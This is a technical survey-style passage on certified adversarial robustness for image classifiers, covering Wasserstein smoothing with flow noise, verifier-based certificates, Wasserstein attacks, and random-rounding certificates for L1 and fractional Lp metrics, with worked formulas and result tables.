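A diagonal step to the next pixel has a grid distance of 2 but a Euclidean distance of only √2, so it is cheaper for an attacker whose budget is Euclidean. The grid distance between two pixels is at most √2 times the Euclidean distance, and the same therefore holds for the two versions of W1. To get a radius for the threat model of Wong and colleagues, we divide the grid radius by √2. If ρ₂ is the Euclidean radius, the condition becomes

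pA > e^(4ρ₂/σ)·pB.

For example, with σ = 0.01, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the grid radius is 0.0162 and the Euclidean radius is 0.0115. The label then holds against any attacker who moves less than 1.15% of the mass by one pixel. Dividing by √2 is necessary only because mass can move diagonally. If an attack moves mass only along rows, both distances are equal, so the full grid radius applies.

Other networks of flows can get closer to the Euclidean distance. *On the Computation of Kantorovich-Wasserstein Distances between 2D-Histograms* (Bassetti, Gualandi and Veneroni) approximates W1 with a flow network whose size grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. For smoothing, we could add flows between diagonal neighbours, count each unit of diagonal flow as √2, and give those flows noise of scale b/√2. The shortest route between two pixels would then be at most 8.2% longer than the straight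 line, so we would divide the radius by 1.082 instead of 1.414, making it 31% larger. But the extra flows also raise the standard deviation of the noise in each interior pixel by 22%. If we reduce b to keep the noise in each pixel the same, the radius grows by only about 7%.

The order of the Wasserstein distance is a separate choice from whether to use grid or Euclidean distance. The second-order distance, W2, multiplies the mass moved by the square of the distance it travels, then takes the square root of the total. Different pixels are at least 1 apart, so squaring a distance never makes it smaller, and W1 is at most W2². A W1 radius of 0.01 therefore gives a W2 radius of 0.1. The guarantee is no stronger despite the larger number, because moving 1% of the mass by one pixel has a W1 distance of 0.01 and a W2 distance of 0.1. Levine and Feizi's general definition omits the root, so under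 that definition the radius stays at 0.01.

### Colour images

A colour image has separate red, green and blue values, called channels. The attack by Wong and colleagues moves mass only within a channel. Levine and Feizi normalise the image so that the three channels together sum to 1, and they require the attacker to preserve the sum of each channel. Transport plans and flow plans then both split into one plan per channel, and W1 is the sum of the distances for the three channels. The system therefore adds independent noise to the flows in each channel and uses the same formula for the radius. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,984 flows in each channel and 5,952 in total.

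The certificate covers only changes that preserve each channel's sum, because flow within the channels cannot turn red into green. It therefore gives no protection against even a slight change in the overall colour balance. Protecting against such changes requires a different decoder, with additional flows between the channels and a stated weight for those flows in the distance.

Hu and colleagues define the distance for colour images differently, so radii from the two papers are not directly comparable. They normalise each channel to sum to 1 and add up the three distances. If the channels have equal mass, their distance is three times Levine and Feizi's, and a certified radius of 0.01 in Levine and Feizi's distance becomes 0.03 in theirs. In general, we convert Levine and Feizi's radius by dividing it by the largest channel's share of the total mass.

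Their corrected threat model also leaves a gap for colour images, because it fixes the total brightness of the whole image but not of each channel. An attacker can dim the red channel evenly and brighten the green one evenly to compensate, and the Wasserstein distance is still zero. This is the same problem as dimming the whole image, and fixing the sum of each channel solves it.

### The certification procedure

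Levine and Feizi adapted the sampling procedure of Cohen and colleagues, with fewer samples and a lower confidence level:

1. Divide the image by the sum of its values over all channels.
2. For each pair of adjacent pixels in each channel, draw an independent Laplace number with standard deviation σ. Subtract it from the upper or left pixel and add it to the other.
3. Run the base classifier on 1,000 such noisy copies and take the most frequent label as the guess for the winner.
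4. Run it on 10,000 fresh copies, count the votes for that label, and compute a lower bound p on its probability at 95% confidence.
5. If p is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise, the grid radius is (σ/2√2)·ln(p/(1 − p)) and the Euclidean radius is (σ/4)·ln(p/(1 − p)).

To predict without a certificate, the system classifies 10,000 noisy copies of the image and returns the most frequent label, or abstains if the vote is too close.

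On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi used values of σ from 0.00005 to 0.001. These look small because the pixel values of a normalised image sum to 1. For an image with an average pixel value of one half, the range corresponds to about 0.08 to 1.5 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. An interior pixel exchanges mass with four neighbours, so the total noise on it has a standard deviation of 2σ.

They trained the base classifier on images with the same kind of noise, using one draw per image in each pass through the data. To save computation, all images in a batch shared the same draw. The certificate is still valid because it doesn't depend on how the network was trained. During certification, however, the 10,000 copies of an image need independent draws, or the confidence bound is invalid.

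At 95% confidence, a run over 10,000 test images could contain up to 500 false certificates on average, compared with ten at the usual failure rate of 0.1%. A fair comparison of Wasserstein radii with published L1 radii therefore requires recomputing them at the same confidence level.

The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 votes go to one label, p is 0.9997 and the Euclidean radius is at most 2.03σ. The tighter Laplace formula, −b·ln(2(1 − p)), raises this limit to 3.71σ with the same noise and votes. Since the transfer rule needs only an L1 radius, any better L1 bound for Laplace noise gives a better Wasserstein certificate.

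## How strong the Wasserstein certificates are

With flow noise, the largest median radius that Levine and Feizi certified in Euclidean Wasserstein distance was 0.0132 on MNIST and 0.000223 on CIFAR-10. The median radius is the largest radius at which the classifier correctly labels and certifies at least half of the test images.

The MNIST radius of 0.0132 lets the attacker move 1.32% of the image's brightness by one pixel. The pixel values of a typical MNIST digit add up to about 100, so this is the brightness of about 1.3 fully white pixels. A CIFAR-10 image with an average pixel value of one half has pixel values that add up to 1,536, so the CIFAR-10 radius of 0.000223 lets the attacker move about a third of one colour value's full range by one pixel. The MNIST radius is 59 times the CIFAR-10 radius but allows only about four times as much brightness to move.

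To measure what the flows contribute, Levine and Feizi also smoothed MNIST classifiers with ordinary Laplace noise on the pixels and halved the L1 radius to get a Wasserstein radius.

| σ | Accuracy, flow noise | Accuracy, pixel noise | Median radius, flow noise | Median radius, pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 98.7% | 98.9% | 0.0101 | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 98.0% | 97.4% | 0.0132 | 0.0053 |
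| 0.02 | 94.0% | 91.1% | 0.0095 | 0.0030 |
| 0.05 | 74.2% | 61.4% | 0 | 0 |

At σ = 0.01, flow noise certifies a radius 2.5 times as large as pixel noise does. With each method at its best σ, the ratio is 2.1. The CIFAR-10 experiments had no pixel-noise baseline, so they do not show how much flow noise helps on colour photographs.

### Why flow noise costs fewer votes

The radius formulas account for only part of this gain. To get a Euclidean Wasserstein radius, we divide the L1 radius by 2 for pixel noise and by √2 for flow noise, so with the same votes, the radius under flow noise would be 1.41 times as large. The rest of the gain comes from the top class winning a larger share of the votes under flow noise. The published radii at σ = 0.01 imply that the lower bound on pA for the median image was 99.5% under flow noise and 95.2% under pixel noise.

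Levine and Feizi explain the difference with a square patch of k × k pixels. Suppose the network relies on the total brightness of the patch, for example to tell whether part of a digit passes through it. Pixel noise adds k² independent draws to this total, so the total has variance k²σ², which is proportional to the patch's area. Flow noise inside the patch only moves brightness between its pixels, so the total changes only through the 4k flows that cross the patch's edge. The variance is then 4kσ², which is proportional to the perimeter.

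At equal σ, flow noise disturbs the total brightness of a k × k block less than pixel noise does only if k is greater than 4. For a single pixel, flow noise has four times the variance. However, pixel noise needs a σ √2 times larger to certify the same Euclidean radius from the same votes, so at equal radius flow noise is better for any k above 2. The advantage is largest for coarse features. For example, only 28 flows cross the line between the left and right halves of an MNIST image, while each half contains 392 pixels, so at equal σ the variance in each half's total brightness is one fourteenth as large with flow noise as with pixel noise.

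The same trade-off applies to patterns other than patches. For vertical stripes that repeat every L pixels, flow noise has 4·sin²(π/L) times the variance of pixel noise, ignoring effects at the image's edge. The variances are equal at L = 6. Coarser stripes are easier to detect under flow noise than under pixel noise, and finer ones are harder. For a checkerboard of single pixels, flow noise has eight times the variance of pixel noise. A network that relies on fine texture could therefore get fewer correct votes under flow noise, so a comparison on photographs would be useful.

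### Longer radii from the same votes

The published radii use the ratio formula, although the tight Laplace formula applies to the same noise and votes. For the median MNIST image, the published radius implies that

ln(pA/(1 − pA)) = 4 × 0.0132/0.01 = 5.28,

so 1 − pA is about 0.0051. The tight formula, converted to Euclidean distance, then gives

−(σ/2)·ln(2(1 − pA)) = 0.005 × 4.59 ≈ 0.023.

Both formulas increase with pA, so the images stay in the same order and the new median is 0.023. This is 74% larger than the published value, and the correction requires no retraining or further sampling. The same correction raises the best CIFAR-10 median from 0.000223 to about 0.00038.

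The low confidence level of 95% makes little difference to the radius here. A lower bound of 99.5% corresponds to about 39 votes out of 10,000 for other labels. At the usual confidence of 99.9%, the same count still gives a radius of about 0.022.

At σ = 0.005, by contrast, the number of samples limits the certified radius. The published median of 0.0101 is the largest radius the ratio formula can give with 10,000 votes, so all the votes for the median image must have gone to the same class. If 100,000 votes were also unanimous, the tight formula would certify 0.024, slightly more than the best recomputed value at σ = 0.01.

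Other noise distributions might do better still. For uniform noise, we apply the L1 formula to the flows and divide by √2. Gaussian noise on the flows doesn't need this division. Moving a mass m by a columns and b rows changes a + b flows by m each, so the flow plan changes by a Euclidean length of m·√(a + b). Because a and b are whole numbers, this is at most m·√(a² + b²), the cost of the move in Euclidean Wasserstein distance. By the triangle inequality, the same bound holds for any combination of moves, so an L2 radius for the flows is also a Euclidean Wasserstein radius, with K = 1.

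The table shows the median MNIST radius for each kind of flow noise, assuming the same votes as in Levine and Feizi's experiments.

| σ | Laplace, as published | Laplace, tight formula | Uniform | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0101 | 0.0186 | 0.0061 | 0.0172 |
| 0.01 | 0.0132 | 0.0230 | 0.0121 | 0.0257 |
| 0.02 | 0.0095 | 0.0135 | 0.0181 | 0.0225 |

The tight Laplace column is calculated from the network's measured votes. The last two columns are predictions, because the votes may differ under another noise. Uniform noise did well in the L1 experiments partly because networks were more accurate under it. Some of that advantage may disappear with flows, since each interior pixel receives the sum of four draws, and such sums have similar distributions for all three types of noise.

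The simplest alternative is to add Gaussian noise to the pixels and divide the L2 radius by √2. With the votes from the pixel-noise experiments, this would give a best median of about 0.012, close to the published result for flow noise. Levine and Feizi tested neither the tight formula nor any of these alternatives.

### Verifying the network without noise

Wegel and colleagues use the same flows but replace the random noise with a verifier, a program that bounds the network's outputs over a whole set of inputs. If the first layer computes Wx + b, we can substitute x = R + Aδ, where R is the reference image and δ the flow plan. The result is a layer with weights WA and bias WR + b that takes flow plans as its input. The rest of the network stays the same, so any verifier that handles L1 balls can certify it:

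1. Choose a reference image R.
2. Compute a flow plan that turns R into the test image.
3. Replace the first layer's weights and bias as above.
4. Run the verifier on an L1 ball around the flow plan. The radius it certifies is also a grid Wasserstein radius for the image.

This avoids the problem Wong and colleagues described, where even a small Wasserstein ball lets each pixel take almost any value. Each new weight is the difference between the old weights of two adjacent pixels, so changing the flow by ε in L1 norm changes a first-layer output by at most ε times the largest such difference. A first layer is therefore easier to certify if its weights vary smoothly across the image.

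Flow plans that produce negative pixel values don't correspond to real images, so Wegel and colleagues also certify a smaller set, the feasible flows, which are the flow plans in the ball for which every entry of R + Aδ is at least zero. This set is a convex polytope, a region with flat faces, and takes more computation to verify than a ball. A complete verifier, which always finds an adversarial example if one exists, gives the exact Wasserstein radius for this set. In an example with a linear classifier, restricting the set to feasible flows increased the certified radius by a factor of about 1.6.

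In the same example, the largest L2 ball that could be certified in flow space had about a tenth of the radius of the largest L1 ball. Gaussian flow noise gives L2 certificates, which would miss most of the available robustness for a classifier like this.

Wegel and colleagues also tested whether the choice of reference image matters. They certified a fully connected three-layer network on 100 MNIST images with FROWN, a verifier that is incomplete, meaning it may fail to prove robustness that exists. They used six reference images: two of random noise, two with all the brightness on one pixel, and two MNIST digits. The average certified radius was similar for all six, but the radii for individual images differed considerably. Taking the largest of the six radii for each image improved the results substantially.

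In exact arithmetic, however, the reference should make no difference. If the attacker changes the flow plan of an image x by η, the first layer outputs W(x + Aη) + b, and the condition for feasible flows becomes x + Aη ≥ 0. Neither expression contains R. The differences probably come from the verifier's search procedure, from rounding, or from flow plans that do not reproduce the image exactly. In the last case, the certificate applies to a different image, so anyone who takes the largest radius should first check that R + Aδ equals the test image.

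The fine-tuned radii were about four times as large as those of a smoothed classifier whose base classifier had a similar accuracy, around 98%. Wegel and colleagues define their distance on the grid, while Levine and Feizi report Euclidean radii, and no conversion is reported for the comparison. If there was none, the ratio falls to 2.8. Using the tight Laplace formula for the smoothed classifier would then reduce it to about 1.6.

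The verifier's certificates have no failure rate, but they depend on the network being small. An incomplete verifier's bounds are slightly too wide at each layer, and these errors accumulate. Wegel and colleagues say programs such as FROWN scale very badly with depth, but they do not claim better guarantees in general. Smoothing uses only the network's votes, so its radius does not depend directly on the number of layers.

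### Attacks and their successors

An attack gives an upper limit on robustness, because the true radius for an image cannot exceed the image's distance to an adversarial example. Wong and colleagues search for such examples by projected gradient descent. They change the image to make the right label less likely, bring the result back inside the Wasserstein ball, and repeat. Finding the nearest point in the ball is slow, so they approximate it by adding an entropy term, which favours spreading brightness evenly over nearby pixels.

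This approximation leaves much of the attacker's budget unused. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) develops an exact projection and compares it with the approximation on 100 MNIST images, with a permitted radius of 0.5. The original attack produced images at an average distance of 0.11, while the new one reached 0.44. The next table gives the accuracy of several networks under both attacks, with the older attack run at its original settings. The trained networks are the ones Wong and colleagues trained to resist their own attack.

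| Network | Radius | Original attack | Exact projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 0.1 | 96.5% | 63.4% |
| MNIST, undefended | 0.5 | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, trained | 0.1 | 95.0% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.001 | 93.0% | 30.3% |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.005 | 85.7% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained | 0.005 | 81.5% | 42.2% |

The trained MNIST network was far less robust than the undefended one at radius 0.1, so training had made it resistant to only one particular attack. Wu and colleagues got better results by training against a stronger attack, with 59.7% accuracy on MNIST at radius 0.5 and 56.8% on CIFAR-10 at 0.005, but these figures are also only upper limits on robustness.

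Hu and colleagues strengthened the original attack by making each pixel's change proportional to its gradient and taking larger steps. The original attack used only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel changed by the same amount before the projection. With the stronger attack, the average distance needed to fool an undefended MNIST network fell from 0.443 to 0.135.

Wegel and colleagues ran an attack directly on the flows, where the projection is simpler. In first experiments, it was about 160 times faster than the original attack, but its adversarial examples were about 1.2 times as far from the clean images.

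The stronger attacks also showed that Wasserstein perturbations need not follow the shapes in the picture. Wong and colleagues had observed that they did, which seemed to distinguish them from ordinary pixel noise. Wu and colleagues could reproduce this effect only with a large entropy term. Their more exact attacks moved brightness at just a few pixels and did not trace the shapes.

Even a strong attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the network's robustness. A second attack by Wu and colleagues reduced the trained MNIST network to 4.8% accuracy at radius 0.1, but only to 39.6% at radius 0.5. The larger ball contains every image in the smaller one, so a perfect attack would have reduced accuracy to 4.8% or lower at radius 0.5 too. The attack failed because its last step forces pixel values back into the range from 0 to 1. Without that step, accuracy fell steadily to zero as the radius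 grew.

That last step is needed to judge what a real attacker could do, because the attacker must submit a valid image. A Wasserstein smoothing certificate also covers normalised images with pixels brighter than the usual maximum, so an attack that tests the certificate can skip the step, which lets it search the whole certified region.

### The gap between certified and attacked radii

Levine and Feizi ran the original attack on their smoothed MNIST classifier at σ = 0.01. The votes have no useful gradient, so at each step they averaged the base classifier's scores over 128 noisy copies of the image and followed the gradient of that average. They checked the smoothed label with 10,000 noisy copies and counted an abstention as a successful attack. The median distance at which the attack succeeded was about 100 times the median certified radius, which puts that distance at roughly 1.

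The certificate could not have come close to this distance, because at σ = 0.01 with 10,000 samples the radius is at most 0.020 with the published formula and 0.037 with the tight one. Certifying a radius of 1 with the same number of samples would require σ of at least 0.27, but the smoothed classifier's accuracy had already fallen to 31.8% at σ = 0.2.

Part of the gap also comes from the weakness of the attack. Hu and colleagues' improved attack reduced the attacked radius of an undefended network. If it reduced the smoothed classifier's attacked radius by the same factor, a gap of 100 would shrink to about 30, and using the tight formula as well would bring it to about 17. These estimates are rough because the factor comes from an undefended network, and noise may make the gradient harder to follow.

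On MNIST, fooling an undefended network takes an average distance of 0.135, still about six times the recomputed certified median of 0.023. The gap is much smaller on CIFAR-10, where an undefended network gets only 30.3% of images right at radius 0.001, a radius 2.6 times the recomputed median of 0.00038. So although the CIFAR-10 certificate is small, it covers a substantial part of the range in which an undefended network fails. But the smoothed classifier is considerably less accurate on unaltered images, getting 77.6% right compared with 94.8% for the undefended network.

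Levine and Feizi found that their classifier resisted attacks better than an undefended network but, at large radii, worse than the networks of Wong and colleagues. They used the original attack, which those networks had been trained against. The trained MNIST network's accuracy fell to 1.1% when the attack used the exact projection, so the ranking needs to be tested again.

### Shifts, blurs and heart recordings

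The certified radii are too small to cover even slight shifts of the whole picture, the kind of change that motivated the Wasserstein threat model. Shifting the whole image by one pixel gives a Wasserstein distance of 1, so a radius of 0.0132 covers a shift of about 1/76 of a pixel. On MNIST digits, Hu and colleagues measured an average distance of 1.0 for a shift of 5% of the image width, 0.5 for a rotation of 5 degrees and 0.3 for a blur three pixels wide. Even the distance for the blur is 13 times the recomputed median radius.

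They also tested whether training against Wasserstein attacks makes a network more robust to these changes. The clearest benefit was for blurred CIFAR-10 images, where accuracy under the three-pixel blur rose from 35.1% to 69.5%. For most shifts and rotations, the network trained this way did worse than an ordinary one. On MNIST digits rotated by 20 degrees, for example, its accuracy was 79.1%, compared with 91.9% for the ordinary network.

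Hu and colleagues suggest two explanations: the training may not reach large enough distances, or the threat model may be too broad. A Wasserstein ball allows brightness to move in a different direction at every pixel, whereas a shift moves all of it the same way. They propose restricting the attacker to smooth movements, but one natural way to do so makes the set of allowed movements non-convex, which their projection method cannot easily handle.

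Flow noise also works for signals over time, where a flow moves part of the signal to the next time step. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (Wang, Xiong and Lou, 2023) applied it to electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. A signal is a single row of values, so the full grid radius applies.

Their attack changed the predicted label for up to 100% of signals in one dataset and up to 62% and 74% in two others. Flow noise recovered some correct labels when the changes were small, but the improvement levelled off beyond a distance of about 0.06. They concluded that the defence has a limited certified range and that time series need their own method.

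The certified results of Wang and colleagues should be read with caution. They used the older ratio formula with σ = 0.01 and averaged the network's scores over 100 noisy copies, without describing a confidence bound. With 100 copies, a valid lower bound on pA at 95% confidence cannot exceed 0.9705, even if every copy gives the right label with full certainty, so the largest radius the formula can support is 0.012. But their certified accuracy keeps falling up to a radius of about 0.1, which implies that some signals have stated radii far above this limit. A radius of 0.1 would require pA to be within about one part in a trillion of 1, which no practical number of samples could establish.

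The certificate also requires the signal's total to stay the same, because flows between time steps cannot change it. The distance formula, however, can be applied to two signals with different totals. One way to cover changes in the total would be to add a noisy flow into and out of the last time step. The total would then vary under the noise, and the network would have to learn to classify signals without relying on it.

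## Designing new noise for metrics close to L1

Wasserstein smoothing applies ordinary Laplace noise to a different representation of the image. We can also certify robustness under a new metric by redesigning the noise. In 2021, Levine and Feizi redesigned the noise for L1 itself, replacing added noise with a kind of random rounding. A year later, they adapted the rounding to a family of metrics that resemble L1 but give small changes more weight.

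### Random rounding instead of added noise

The method divides the range of each pixel value, from 0 to 1, into bins of width Λ. It draws a random offset s uniformly between 0 and Λ and places dividers at s, s + Λ, s + 2Λ and so on. The end bins are cut off at 0 and 1, and the base classifier receives the midpoint of the bin that contains the pixel value.

Two values that differ by δ fall into different bins when a divider lies between them. The dividers are Λ apart and their position is random, so this happens with probability δ/Λ, or with certainty if δ is at least Λ. With Λ = 0.5, for example, the values 0.3 and 0.4 fall into different bins with probability 0.2.

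Suppose we round an image and an altered version at L1 distance r, using the same dividers for both. The probability that any pixel changes bins is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual pixels, which is at most r/Λ. In all other draws, the base classifier receives the same input for both images and returns the same label. Each label's share of the votes can therefore change by at most r/Λ, which makes it Lipschitz in L1 with constant 1/Λ. Uniform noise between −λ and λ has the same limit with Λ = 2λ, so the label holds for the same radius:

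r < (Λ/2)·(pA − pB).

Random rounding gives better certificates than uniform noise because the system can compute the votes exactly and because networks classify the rounded images more accurately.

### Sharing one offset across all pixels

The proof adds up probabilities for single pixels, and this sum is a valid upper bound even if the offsets of different pixels depend on each other. The bound for uniform noise is valid only if the pixels receive independent noise. Suppose an image has two pixels, the system adds the same random number between −0.5 and 0.5 to both, and the base classifier returns label A if the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.4. The shared noise cancels in the comparison, so the image (0.8, 0.2) always gets label A and the image (0.6, 0.4) never does. The L1 distance between them is 0.4, so the uniform-noise bound would limit the change in A's vote share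 to 0.4, but the share drops from 1 to 0.

With random rounding, the system can derive all the offsets from a single draw. Image files store values in steps of 1/255, so the dividers only need to be placed halfway between steps, which leaves 255·Λ possible offsets for each pixel. Independent offsets for d values would give (255·Λ)^d combinations, so Levine and Feizi draw one offset and add a fixed shift for each pixel, wrapping around at Λ. Each pixel's offset is still uniform, as the proof requires, but only 255·Λ different rounded copies of the image are possible. The system runs the base classifier on every copy and counts the votes, so pA and pB are exact and the certificate has no failure rate. At the highest noise level in the experiments, Λ is about 12.1, and the classifier runs on 3,091 copies instead of the usual 100,000 random samples.

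The shifts come from a pseudorandom generator, and the system has to store them with the classifier and reuse them for every image. If it drew new shifts for each input, the original and the altered image would have different dividers and the proof would fail.

Giving every pixel the same offset would also be valid, but it works badly when the bins are wider than the pixel range. An offset above 1 leaves no divider inside the range, so the pixel becomes 0.5 whatever its value was. With Λ = 12.1 and equal offsets, this would happen to every pixel in about 92% of the copies, and the base classifier would receive a plain grey image. With different offsets, each copy keeps some information about roughly 8% of the pixel values.

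### Results against uniform noise

The next table compares the two methods' certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, using the best noise level and the better of two training methods at each radius.

| L1 radius | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 71.1 | 60.4 | 47.1 | 38.6 | 27.1 |
| Random rounding, exact votes | 72.3 | 63.1 | 51.3 | 42.7 | 36.5 |

Uniform noise reaches 27% at radius 4 here, higher than the 18% given earlier from Yang and colleagues' results, because this comparison includes stability training, which penalises the network for changing its output under noise. Random rounding does better at every radius, most of all at radius 4. It is also faster, taking 0.41 seconds on average to certify an image at the highest noise level, compared with 13.44 seconds for uniform noise on the same graphics card.

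To find out where the gain comes from, Levine and Feizi also tested random rounding with independent offsets and the usual sampling. At medium noise levels this did about as well as uniform noise, so most of the gain there comes from exact votes. With exact votes, no confidence bound is needed, and the formula can use the true pB instead of 1 − pA. An image can then have a certificate even if the winning class gets less than half the votes.

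At high noise levels, most of the gain comes from the rounding. When uniform noise is wide, any noisy value between 1 − λ and λ could have come from any original value, so it carries no information, and the network has to learn to ignore the whole range. With rounding, a pixel without information always has the value 0.5, which is much easier to ignore. A denoising network did not close the gap in any of the three versions that Levine and Feizi tried, even though a simple formula converts a single noisy pixel from one form to the other.

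### Random bin widths

With a fixed bin width, the probability of separating two values rises in a straight line and stays at 1 once their difference reaches Λ. If the width is random too, the probability for a difference z is the average over all widths:

h(z) = P(Λ ≤ z) + z·E[1/Λ, counting only widths above z].

Each fixed-width curve is concave (it never gets steeper as z grows), so their average is also concave. Levine and Feizi (2022) show in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models* that the right mix of widths can produce any smooth, increasing, concave function that starts at 0 and never exceeds 1.

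This gives certificates for every distance of the form

d(x, x′) = g₁(|x₁ − x′₁|) + g₂(|x₂ − x′₂|) + … ,

with one such function g for each pixel value. They call these distances elementwise-concave metrics. Their theorem states that if the separation probability hᵢ(z) is at most gᵢ(z) for every pixel value i and every difference z, then no label's vote share can differ by more than d(x, x′) between two images. The proof is the same as for L1, except that we add up gᵢ instead of δ/Λ.

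The base classifier gets the most information when h equals g, the highest separation probability that the theorem allows. The recipe for a smooth g is:

1. Draw widths between 0 and 1 with density −z·g″(z).
2. Use width 1 with probability g′(1).
3. In the remaining cases, which have probability 1 − g(1), use a single bin for the whole range, which hides the value completely.

The slope of h at z is the average of 1/Λ over the widths above z. As z increases past a width, that width stops contributing 1/z to the average, so the slope falls at a rate of density/z, which means h″(z) = −density/z. Setting h equal to g gives the density in step 1, which is never negative because g is concave. At z = 1, only bins of width exactly 1 still contribute to the slope, which gives the probability in step 2.

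The functions may differ between pixels, and they need not come from an Lp distance. For example, a function could rise in proportion to the size of the change up to 0.1 and then stay constant. A mix of bins of width 0.1 and completely hidden values produces exactly this curve.

The method cannot certify L2 or any other distance with p above 1. Certifying L2 would require the probability of separating two values that differ by z to be at most c·z² for some constant c. If we split that difference into n equal steps, a divider that separates the two values must also separate the ends of at least one step. The probability is therefore at most n·c·(z/n)² = c·z²/n for every n, so it is zero and the base classifier receives no information about the image. In 2022, Levine and Feizi still considered exact L2 certificates at ImageNet scale an open problem.

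### A worked example with p = 1/2

The Lp distance for p below 1 is (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p). It is not a true norm, because it violates the triangle inequality, but the sum inside the brackets is a valid metric. We certify the sum first and then raise the radius to the power 1/p. The function for each pixel value is g(z) = z^p/α, where α is at least 1 and a larger α means more noise. The recipe then becomes:

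- with probability (1 − p)/α, draw a uniform number between 0 and 1 and raise it to the power 1/p to get the width;
- with probability p/α, use width 1;
- with probability 1 − 1/α, hide the value.

If p = 1/2 and α = 1, half of the bins have width 1. These bins have a 0.25 probability of separating two pixel values that differ by 0.25. The other half have a width Λ equal to the square of a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Half of these bins are at most 0.25 wide and always separate the values, which contributes 0.5 to this group's probability. The wider ones separate the values with probability 0.25/Λ and contribute another 0.25, for a total of 0.75. The overall probability is the average of 0.25 and 0.75, which is 0.5, the square root of 0.25. With α = 10, it falls to 0.05.

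Now suppose α = 10 and the top two labels have vote shares of 0.75 and 0.15, a margin of 0.6. A change of size r in the summed metric Σ√|δᵢ| can move each share by at most r/10, so the label holds for

r < (10/2)·0.6 = 3.

The L1/2 distance is the square of this sum, so the L1/2 radius is 9. An attacker at this limit could change three values from one end of the range to the other, or six values by 0.25. If each value changes by only a single step of 1/255, the certificate covers changes to up to 47 values.

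### Exact certificates with random widths

For stored images, the widths are multiples of 1/255, and differences between neighbouring values of g replace its derivatives in the recipe. Counting all the votes is harder than with a fixed width because combinations of width and offset have unequal probabilities, so they cannot simply be paired up across pixels.

Using the same random width for all pixels would avoid this problem, but it performs poorly. The whole image would be hidden with probability 1 − 1/α, and the votes would satisfy a stricter guarantee than the target metric requires. Levine and Feizi instead look for a list of B equally likely combinations, some of them repeated, whose separation probability comes close to g without exceeding it. An integer optimisation program finds such a list in about ten minutes. Each pixel then goes through the same list from its own fixed starting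 point. With B = 1,000·α, the separation probability is at most 0.02/α below the target. This gap makes the noisy images slightly less informative, but the certificate is still exact.

The final formula also accounts for ties. For the winning label c, the Lp radius is the smallest value, over all other labels c′, of

[(α/2)·(p_c − p_c′ − t/B)]^(1/p),

where t is 1 if a tie would go to c′ and 0 if it would go to c. The guarantee includes changes at exactly this radius.

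The exact method requires every input value to be a multiple of 1/q between 0 and 1, with q = 255 for ordinary images. Image files meet this requirement, but inputs rescaled to arbitrary decimals before the rounding step do not. A version with random sampling accepts any values between 0 and 1 but has the usual failure rate.

### What the gain over plain conversion consists of

An L1 radius R already gives an Lp radius of

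max(R, R^(1/p)).

The first term is valid because the Lp distance is at least the L1 distance when p is below 1. The second comes from the earlier norm conversion, where an L1 radius is also a valid radius for the sum of |δᵢ|^p. In the worked example, L1 rounding with Λ = 10 and the same margin of 0.6 gives R = 3. Squaring this gives an L1/2 radius of 9, the same as the radius from random widths.

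So at this noise level, the whole gain comes from the network's accuracy and none from the formula. Both methods hide a pixel value with probability 1 − 1/α. When L1 rounding does not hide the value, it places one divider at a random point, so the network receives only whether the value is above or below that point. With random widths and p = 1/2, half of the visible values get narrower bins, with a median width of 0.25, which gives the network more precise information about them. At α = 18 on CIFAR-10, the base classifier labelled 49.5% of noisy images correctly with L1 rounding, 60.8% with random widths at p = 1/2, and 65.4% at p = 1/3. Because the width varies, Levine and Feizi give the network both ends of each bin. Giving it only the midpoint reduced the gain.

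This accuracy comes with weaker protection against faint, widespread changes. In the example, the L1 certificate covers one-step changes to as many as 764 values, while the L1/2 certificate covers only 47. Converting an L1 certificate is also better when α = 1, because it can give an L1/2 radius of up to 0.5, while random widths give at most 0.25.

The next table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, again using the better training method for each entry. The third column converts the radius back to the summed metric, where changing one value completely has size 1.

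| Metric | Radius | As a sum | Conversion from L1 | Random widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1/2 | 10 | 3.2 | 42.7 | 56.7 |
| L1/2 | 40 | 6.3 | 28.7 | 42.3 |
| L1/2 | 80 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.3 |
| L1/3 | 90 | 4.5 | 35.5 | 55.7 |
| L1/3 | 360 | 7.1 | 24.8 | 44.1 |
| L1/3 | 720 | 9.0 | 6.1 | 20.8 |

At an L1/3 radius of 720, the share of certified images is over 14 percentage points higher with random widths than with conversion. The classifier also labels 64.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 50.1% for conversion.

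The radii look enormous only because the distance raises a sum to the power 1/p. Changing nine values completely gives a sum of 9, so the L1/2 distance is 9² = 81 and the L1/3 distance is 9³ = 729. Radii of 80 and 720 therefore correspond to slightly less than nine complete changes, or about three colour pixels. They are also close to the most that α = 18 can certify, since the radius for the sum never exceeds α/2 = 9. An image reaches them only if the winning class leads by more than 99% of the votes.

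Raising α to 30 extends the range but lowers accuracy on unaltered images, which was 52.6% for the classifier with random widths. At an L1/2 radius of 210, or about 14.5 complete changes, random widths certified 14.2% of images and conversion certified 6.2%.

The method also works on ImageNet. In a test on 500 images, one classifier certified many at L1/2 radii close to 80 while keeping over 50% ordinary accuracy. Such a radius again corresponds to about nine of the 150,528 values in each image.

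### Certificates for a few changed pixels

As p approaches 0, |δ|^p approaches 1 for any nonzero change, so the summed metric becomes the L0 distance. The rounding also becomes simpler, because each value is either visible exactly or hidden completely. The system can divide the pixel values into α groups and make α copies of the image, each showing one group. Changing one value affects one copy, and therefore at most one vote. With 25 groups, a label that leads by 16 votes to 5 still wins after any five changes, since the worst result is 11 to 10. To count changed pixels instead of changed colour values, the system keeps the three colour values of a pixel in the same group.

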